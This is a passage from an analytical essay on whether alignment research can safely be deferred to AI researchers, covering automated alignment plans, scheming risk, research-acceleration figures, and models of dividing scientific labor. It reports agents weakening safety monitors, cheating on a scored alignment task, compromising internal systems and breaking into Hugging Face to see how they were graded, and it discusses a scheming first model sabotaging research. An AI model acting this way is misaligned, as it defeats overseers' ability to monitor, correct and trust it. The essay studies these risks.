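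Avoiding autonomy by design defers the problem only if people build agents anyway. A developer who built only systems without goals would not need to know how machines come to choose their own. For that developer, Scientist AI would be an answer, provided tests confirmed that goals didn't arise anyway. But most leading AI companies are building agents, so the question remains open for them. If they used a Scientist AI as a guardrail, they would be managing the danger of agents with unknown goals without learning how those goals form or change.

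## Leaving the remaining problems to AI researchers

If people can't work out how an AI system's goals form, perhaps AI systems can. Some leading companies plan to build systems good enough to do alignment research, then have them work on the problems people haven't solved.

In 2022, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that people can solve only a tiny share of all possible problems, and that a complete solution to alignment may not be among them. He therefore proposed the smaller goal of building an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. He was explicitly deferring the full problem until such a system could help with it.

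In July 2023 OpenAI created a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview with Leike, describes the team's goal as building a trustworthy, human-level alignment researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. Asked on another podcast, 80,000 Hours, how to align a system vastly smarter than people, Leike said "I don't have an answer". He thought people only had to align the next model, which was much easier.

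Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI broke up the team. In 2025, Arb Research found no named successor, but listed "make AI solve it" as an agenda that most of the industry funds. OpenAI still hopes that automated research "could help us solve alignment", and *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives this as one reason the company is trying to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The paper also says that OpenAI doesn't yet know how to let AI take over AI research completely and keep the results aligned.

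### Where the plan needs trust

The argument for the plan runs roughly as follows:

1. People may be unable to align systems far more capable than themselves.
2. They can align a system about as capable as a good human researcher, at least well enough to use it.
3. It is easier to judge alignment research than to produce it, so people can check the system's work.
4. A company can run thousands of copies of the system, so the research goes much faster.
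5. The copies help to align a slightly more capable system, which helps to align the one after that.
6. If each step is small enough, the chain eventually reaches systems that people could never have aligned by themselves.

At step 2, people have to trust an AI system before anyone has solved alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI, calls the first system in the chain Agent 0 and notes that the plan requires it not to be scheming. If it were, it could sabotage the research meant to align its successors. To rule that out, people would want to know what goals its training had produced, but finding that out is one of the problems they hoped to hand over.

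Leike answered that the first system needn't be fully aligned. It wouldn't need access to the open internet, and it wouldn't have to reveal everything it knew, as long as it was sometimes helpful. That makes step 2 much easier. People could also use methods from control research, but these rely heavily on checking the system's work, so they move the difficulty to step 3.

Companies have given their agents much more freedom than Leike's proposal required. OpenAI's agents work inside the systems it uses for research, and in July 2026 the company temporarily shut down part of those systems after finding that agents had compromised them. In October it reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). An agent that weakens monitoring is a poor candidate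 for Agent 0, even if it has no secret goal and is only removing an obstacle to its task.

### How much AI research is automated

In November, a second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes gives the main figures. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

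OpenAI cautioned that the rise in the success rate doesn't measure ability alone, because researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. If they learned to give agents the tasks agents do well, the rate would go up even with the same model. In its September report, OpenAI also said that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention, and that agents did very little high-level planning.

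Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is more cautious. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of Google's AI research. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

Agents can do much of the work on a project without greatly speeding up the whole. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and agents do half of the work ten times as fast. The project now takes 50 + 5 = 55 hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could only double its speed, because people would still need 50 hours to do the other half.

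Six weeks after DeepMind's report, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements may be compatible if agents help with many steps but people still limit the pace. Incentives may also explain some of the difference, since an executive explaining a run of quick releases has a reason to sound impressed and a lab publishing a safety report has a reason to sound calm.

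### Experiments in automated alignment research

Most of those figures cover AI research in general. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether agents can do alignment research in particular.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a small model of the problem of supervising an AI system smarter than its supervisors. A weak language model acts as the teacher and trains a stronger one with its own, often mistaken, answers. The score is the share of the gap between them that the strong model recovers:

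score = (strong model's result − teacher's result) / (strong model's best possible result − teacher's result)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model could get 80% with perfect training but gets 75%, the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents, which could run experiments and share findings on a forum, reached 0.97 after another five days and 800 hours of combined work. Their work cost about $18,000. On tasks they hadn't seen, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its full-scale training system.

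The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Another ran a piece of code and used the result instead of having the model predict whether the code worked. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. It had deliberately picked a problem with a single objective score, and it says that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat.

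*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) moved closer to what companies do in practice. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods against ten known failures, one at a time. The failures included deception, flattering users, and giving in to prompts designed to get round a model's rules. For deception, the best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored close to the released one on the ten failures.

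This is useful alignment work, and agents did it well. The word "well-characterized" in the title is important because somebody had already noticed each failure, defined it and built a test for it, which gave the agents a score to improve. Their success doesn't explain how training produces deception. A better score also doesn't prove that a failure is gone, since Jan Dubiński, Jan Betley and colleagues found that common repairs can leave misalignment that appears only after certain triggers.

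Agents do worse when the problem is less sharply defined. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents got the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but fell short on the research. Two papers are a tiny sample, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found similar limits. People still played a pivotal part in creating new benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas, and research agents weren't good enough at locating where a piece of work had cheated, which limits how much they can help check other agents.

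### What the mathematical proofs show

The best evidence for the plan comes from mathematics, where AI systems have had ideas that people had sought for decades without success. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether they can break down. OpenAI published a solution in September 2026. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, and that it shows the equations producing infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had a better start than it seemed, but they still produced a complete proof.

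A computer has checked that proof. For such a check, someone writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a fairly small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A false step fails the check no matter who wrote the proof or whether they were honest. People only need to make sure that the formal theorem means what they think it means. So step 3 of the plan holds almost perfectly in mathematics, and step 2 hardly matters.

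Suppose an AI researcher proposes an account of goal formation in which a certain training method gives a model the goal of helping its users, and the model keeps that goal as it learns. No program can check this account, because nobody can state it as a theorem. To do so, someone would have to define "having a goal" in terms of a network's weights and describe every situation the model might meet.

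People could still test the account like any other scientific theory, by checking whether its predictions come true, as Brown and Young did for agents in mazes. But the most important predictions are about what a very capable model would do once it could cause serious harm, and nobody can safely put a model in that position to find out. A theory might therefore pass every test that people could run and still be wrong about what such a model would do.

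Even in mathematics, people may want more than a correct answer. Also in September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, published a joint declaration, which Tao (2026) posted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim of understanding. Solving famous problems used to be a good proxy, because anyone who solved one almost certainly had a new idea that others could learn from. AI companies can now produce solutions faster than mathematicians can absorb them.

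Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the medallists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. A group of mathematicians may be able to interpret what an AI system produces, as they do with one another's work.

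Nguyen's argument is strong when a proof exists, because people can rely on the result while they work to understand the proof. The medallists' worry is more serious for alignment, where people would have to understand a proposed solution to know whether it solved the problem. The declaration also points out that years of working on problems teach people to ask new questions. If agents did most alignment research, fewer people might learn enough to judge it.

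### Mistakes that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues focus on a danger that would remain even if Agent 0 were perfectly honest. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from "fuzzy" tasks, such as deciding what an experiment implies. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, but alignment has many that are hard to check, and people's judgement on these is systematically flawed.

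Leike answered this concern in 2022 by arguing that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal, they will have the same trouble with proposals from other people, so automation doesn't make the problem worse. Bowkis and colleagues reply that AI researchers' mistakes will be harder to spot than human ones, partly because of training. If reviewers would catch 90 of an agent's 100 typical mistakes, training it on their feedback will tend to remove those 90 and leave the ten they miss, so the work will look almost perfect. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.

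Agents that share weights and training data are also likely to make the same mistakes, which matters when combining evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming, and it passes five tests. An honest model always passes, and a scheming one passes each test 20% of the time.

| How the tests are related | Chance that a scheming model passes all five | Chance that this model is scheming |
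|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2⁵ = 0.032% | About 1 in 28,000 |
| All share one blind spot | 20% | About 1 in 46 |

Even if each test is sound and the company reports each result correctly, it will underestimate the risk by a factor of about 600 if it treats the tests as independent when they share a blind spot. In most sciences later work exposes such errors, as it did with the ether, but alignment researchers might discover the error only after a company had released a dangerous model.

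The paper is mostly argument rather than measurement, but researchers could test its central comparison. They could plant similar flaws in alignment papers by people and by agents, collect the flaws that each makes naturally, and measure what share of each kind reviewers catch. If reviewers did equally well with people's and agents' papers, Leike's answer would look much stronger.

In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a case for automating alignment research that takes most of these worries into account. He thinks people have a real chance of doing it safely, and that it may be essential, because AI could improve too quickly for human researchers to keep up. But he says the AI researchers must not be scheming, or people must be able to get good work out of them anyway. People must also be able to evaluate that work, and companies must put enough time and computing power into the research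 before they build something much more dangerous.

Carlsmith would begin with experimental work, which is easier to check, and use it to get better at detecting scheming and evaluating arguments. He would rely on agents for the conceptual questions, such as what a model's behaviour in tests implies about its behaviour elsewhere, only after that. This order is sensible, and the 2026 experiments suggest that the experimental work has begun. Bowkis and colleagues would object that experimental work also involves many small, fuzzy judgements, such as which behaviours to look for. They see little progress on training agents to make such judgements well. The two main options are to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over, or to split a hard judgement into easier ones. Neither option yet deals with shared blind spots.

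The condition about time depends more on companies than on researchers. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety work grew by 77% between January and September 2026, by the company's own rough count, and that in September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Slowing down one model may not be enough. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because they might have critical hacking abilities, and the computing power used to train them by reinforcement learning fell by 59% within a week. Training on the company's other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

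## When is it reasonable to set a problem aside?

Anyone who leaves the hardest parts of alignment to future AI researchers is betting that those parts will be easier to solve later. Scientists have often made the same kind of bet, and some of the most admired work in science depended on it.

### The case for working on what can be solved

In the 1960s the biologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble". He thought nobody admires a scientist for failing at a problem beyond their abilities, and that good scientists study "the most important problems they think they can solve". An easy problem with little bearing on anything would not meet this standard.

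Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, suggested in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that one reason the natural sciences advance quickly is that scientists need not choose problems "because they urgently need solution". They can leave a question alone until somebody has the tools for it.

Isaac Newton's refusal to guess at the cause of gravity is probably the best example of reasonably setting a problem aside. Astronomers could use his law to calculate orbits without knowing why bodies attract each other, and they could check the results against observations. Halley's comet came back in 1758, as Edmond Halley had predicted. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within one degree of the place that Urbain Le Verrier had calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Many of Newton's critics insisted on a mechanical cause, such as invisible whirlpools of matter, but none of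 their theories predicted orbits nearly as well.

Albert Einstein gave a deeper account of gravity in 1915, in which mass curves space and time. One of his best pieces of evidence was a tiny discrepancy between Mercury's orbit and Newton's law. Astronomers could detect it only because they had spent so long applying the law, so putting off the question of what causes gravity had helped to answer it.

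Calculus is a stranger case, because its early users relied on steps that made no logical sense. To find how steeply the curve x² rises at a point, they compared its height there with its height a tiny distance h further on:

((x + h)² − x²) / h = 2x + h

To find the slope of the curve y = x², early users of calculus divided the change in y, 2xh + h², by a small change in x, h, and got 2x + h. They then dropped the h and gave the answer as 2x. This was inconsistent, because they treated h as nonzero when they divided by it and as zero when they dropped it. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley mocked terms like h as "the ghosts of departed quantities". He was right about the logic, but mathematicians kept using the method for most of a century because their answers agreed with geometry and with the motions of real objects.

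Mathematicians returned to the foundations of calculus when they began to run into trouble. In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a theorem about infinite sums, and five years later Niels Abel pointed out a sum that contradicted it. Over the following decades, mathematicians replaced infinitely small quantities with limits. In modern terms, the slope of x² is 2x because 2x + h comes as close to 2x as anyone likes if h is small enough, so h never has to be zero.

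### The cases compared

The table compares these two successes with the cases from biology, physics and AI. "Possibly both" means that a model with hidden goals could itself be an opponent, and that companies may release more capable systems before anyone has the answer.

| Deferred problem | Did anyone say so? | Could people check progress without the answer? | Opponent or deadline | Who bore the cost | How it ended |
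|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What causes gravity | Yes | Yes, against the sky | Neither | Hardly anyone | Einstein's theory, 1915 |
| Why calculus works | Yes, mainly critics | Yes, against geometry and physics | Neither | Hardly anyone | Limits, in the nineteenth century |
| Whether bacteria mate | No | Yes, in medical work | Neither | Biologists, who started late | An experiment in 1946 |
| What thousands of genes do | Rarely | Partly | Neither, though patients are waiting | Patients, and young scientists who chose obscure genes | Still open |
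| What quantum mechanics means | Sometimes | Yes, by experiment | Neither | The few physicists who worked on it | Bell's theorem, but the measurement problem is still open |
| How a mind finds what is relevant | At first | Only in simplified worlds | Neither | Researchers who hoped to explain intelligence | Language models bypassed it |
| Why deep networks generalise | Yes | Yes, on inputs like those in the tests | Neither, for most uses | Few people so far | Still open |
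| How to stop attacks on models | Yes | Poorly, because attackers adapt | Opponents | Users | Still open |
| Which goals training produces | Mostly | Only in situations the tests cover | Possibly both | Potentially everyone | Still open |
| How systems change after release | Not until recently | Partly, by testing again | A deadline, if companies release models whose weights change | Users, and people their agents affect | Still open, but researchers now say so |
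| Whether agents will revise their goals | Sometimes | Hardly | Possibly both | Potentially everyone | Still open |
| How to align AI far more capable than people | Yes | Only where people can reliably judge the work | Possibly both | Potentially everyone | Still open |

In the deferrals that ended well, researchers could check their work against something that didn't depend on the missing answer, and nobody was trying to fool them. Announcing the deferral seems to matter less by itself. Genetics recovered from a deferral that bacteriologists never announced, while companies still can't stop prompt injection even though they regularly announce that it is unsolved.

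However, a dozen cases can't establish a rule, and more than half of these are still unresolved. People also remember deferrals selectively. Textbooks include the story of Newton and gravity because it turned out well, but a question that a field puts off and never returns to may be forgotten.

Leaded petrol is an example of a deferral that went badly. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for banning it. The committee explicitly deferred the question for a sensible reason. It had only a short period of exposure to go on, so it asked for further studies as more people used the fuel. But the government didn't fund the studies. For about forty years, most of the research came from a laboratory that the industry paid for, while cars spread lead through every large city.

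Critics of deferral are also biased, because they remember Joshua Lederberg and John Bell, who made progress on neglected questions, and forget the people who spent their careers on such questions without making any.

### Whether the defence applies to an urgent problem

Kuhn's remark is awkward for alignment researchers to rely on, because he was contrasting scientists with engineers and doctors, who often have to take problems as they come. Elsewhere in the book he used a cure for cancer and a lasting peace as examples of pressing problems that may not make good scientific puzzles, since they may have no solution. Much of alignment research resembles engineering or medicine in that researchers can't simply wait for better tools, because they don't decide when companies will release more capable systems.

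When doctors can't cure a disease, they treat its symptoms, which is reasonable as long as the treatment helps the patient. Similarly, it can be reasonable to work on something easier than an urgent problem, provided the easier work helps with the urgent one in time.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher's theory of scientific importance helps to explain this difference. As Brown (2010) describes it in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, research matters because it connects, perhaps through several other questions, to a practical need or to something people are naturally curious about. Brown thinks curiosity is too weak a basis for the importance of pure science, but a physicist whose calculation turns out to have no practical use may still have satisfied somebody's curiosity. Alignment researchers mostly justify their work by a practical need, so a proxy problem loses most of its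 value if it turns out to have no connection with keeping AI systems safe.

That connection is hard to check. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the risk that a more capable AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model or only taught it to do well on the tests. Alignment researchers have nothing as good as the observations of the planets that Newton's followers could use to correct their mistakes.

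Setting alignment problems aside also puts people at risk who had no part in the decision, whereas hardly anyone suffered because Newton couldn't explain gravity. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026), who was leaving to join METR, argues that competition pushes every leading AI company to spend too little on safety, because a company loses too much by falling behind, while society as a whole bears the risk. When the people who choose to wait would bear only a small part of the harm if they were wrong, their willingness to wait is weak evidence that waiting is reasonable.

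### How to divide the researchers

A field can set a problem aside while some researchers keep working on it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a group of chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule by one of two methods. They all agreed that one method was more promising, so each sensibly chose it, and they still haven't solved the problem. Each extra person on a method usually adds less than the one before, so the group would have done better to send some chemists to the less promising method.

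A version of Kitcher's model shows what the dispute over alignment turns on. Suppose the field has 500 researchers. They can work on an empirical route, which means testing models and repairing what goes wrong, or on a foundational one, such as a theory of how goals form. If n people take the empirical route and m take the foundational one, the chances of success are:

empirical route: 0.6 × (1 − e^(−n/100))

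foundational route: 0.3 × (1 − e^(−m/100))

The numbers in this example are invented. If everyone works on the empirical route, it has about a 60% chance of success. Moving ten people to foundations lowers that chance by only 0.04 percentage points and gives the foundational route a nearly 3% chance of success.

The best division depends on how the two routes combine. If they succeed or fail independently and either is enough, the field fails only when both fail. If the field needs both, its chance of success is the product of their two chances. The table also includes a slow version, in which foundational work progresses twenty times more slowly (m/2000 instead of m/100).

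| People on foundations | Either route is enough | Either is enough, slow foundations | Both are needed | Both are needed, slow foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 64.1% | 59.6% | 7.0% | 0.4% |
| 187 | 68.2% | 58.5% | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| 250 | 67.4% | 56.7% | 15.2% | 1.9% |
| 344 | 62.7% | 49.9% | 13.8% | 2.2% |

If either route is enough on its own, a field does best to put about 187 people on foundations, even though foundations are only half as promising as the other route. The first 50 of them provide more than half of the gain. If foundational work is slow, the best number falls to about 40, and those 40 raise the chance of success by less than 0.05 percentage points, so a field that ignored foundations would lose almost nothing.

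If the field needs both routes, leaving either one unstaffed guarantees failure, and the best division is 250 people on each. If foundational work is slow, the best division puts about 344 people on it and still fails nearly 98% of the time. In that case, extra time would help much more than moving researchers around.

Two people could agree about everything today's models do and still disagree about what researchers should work on. Those who think the field studies what is easy to study rather than what matters most tend to believe that testing and repair can't succeed without a theory. Their opponents tend to believe that testing and repair can succeed without one, or that the theory would arrive too late to help. To settle this, it would help to know whether repairs made without a theory keep working as models become more capable, which counting papers can't show.

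The exact figures depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that the two methods couldn't both succeed, which in this example would put about 215 people on foundations. He also considered methods that need a critical mass. Suppose the foundational route reached its full 30% chance at 200 people but progressed slowly until it had a sizeable group. One of Kitcher's formulas would then give 20 people a 0.8% chance of success, compared with 5.4% in the version above.

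Researchers also have to know what everyone else is working on. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between two equally valuable projects, one of which needed more people to succeed. Each scientist chose the project where their own contribution would add most. When they could see all their colleagues' choices, most chose the harder project, which was the right division. When each could see only nearby colleagues, more chose the easier one, and once their view covered less than about an eighth of the simulated space, nobody chose the harder one. They neglected it because they had too little information, not because they were lazy or afraid of hard problems. This is a good reason to keep publishing rough surveys of who works on what in alignment, even if the estimates are poor.

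### Waiting while models are weak

Anthropic publishes reports on the danger from its models and has METR review them. In 2025 the company called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the company has since raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

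In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess in October that the risk as of July was indeed low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

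This judgement partly supports the people who chose to wait. While models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, an unsolved alignment problem can't lead to one, and researchers can use the time to learn from real systems. But that protection is temporary, because companies are working hard to make models more capable. At the rate METR has measured, the length of task that models can finish grows about tenfold in a year. A good record with this year's models would be some evidence about next year's if safety came mostly from alignment methods, but a good record that comes from weakness is little evidence about how safe stronger models will be.

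The change may also be sudden. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

### Conditions for a reasonable deferral

Researchers who put off a foundational problem should first state what they are assuming in the meantime. This takes almost no effort, and it lets others object, as Leibniz did to Newton. For example, a company could write in a system card that its test results apply only to a model with an empty memory.

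They should also name a trigger, something observable that would make them return to the problem. Cauchy and his successors got one by luck when their theorems began to fail. Alignment researchers need to choose theirs in advance, because the first clear sign of failure might be a disaster. The thresholds in AI companies' safety policies are the most serious attempt at this so far, and they show how difficult it is. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The blogger's summary reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area were no longer informative, because models now do too well on them. Anthropic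 had also changed the threshold since its previous report. It may have had good reasons, but a trigger is easier to miss if it can be changed.

Someone also has to act when the trigger is reached, and the plan for leaded petrol failed at this step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company may well need flexibility when its competitors have promised nothing, but if it keeps that flexibility, outsiders can't count on it to return to a problem at the agreed point.

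A few people should stay on the problem while everyone else works on something easier. Geologists in the 1920s and 1930s had what looked like rigorous proof that no force could move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a handful of others kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it, even if they were unreasonable at the time. Their colleagues accepted in the 1960s that continents move. If a problem needs a critical mass of researchers, a few people may achieve little, but they can still train others and recognise a promising idea. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, stresses how hard it is in practice to move scientists from one method to another. A field that keeps nobody on a problem may therefore be unable to return to it quickly. Physics punished the people who stayed on its problem, and other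 fields shouldn't do the same.

Finally, and most importantly, people must be able to notice and recover if the deferral turns out to be a mistake. Bacteriologists stated no assumptions and named no trigger, but their mistake delayed them by perhaps ten or fifteen years and did no irreparable damage.

Some evidence suggests that failures in AI are still recoverable. In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded on a test. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that such incidents support their "continuity hypothesis". The agents' behaviour became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm, and the public reaction was fierce. If that pattern continues, developers will get more warnings and have time to respond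 to them.

The weakness of this argument is that Kapoor and Narayanan also describe the agents as incompetent at hiding their tracks. More capable agents may be better at it, and people would then see fewer incidents even if just as many were happening. Companies can also miss problems that nobody is hiding. The August report disclosed that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

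Developers can do a lot to keep failures recoverable, such as limiting what an agent can access and keeping an earlier version of the model ready to replace it. That may not be enough for some systems. In those cases, developers can still set the foundational problem aside if they also put off the work that depends on solving it, since deferral is risky only when that work continues in the meantime.
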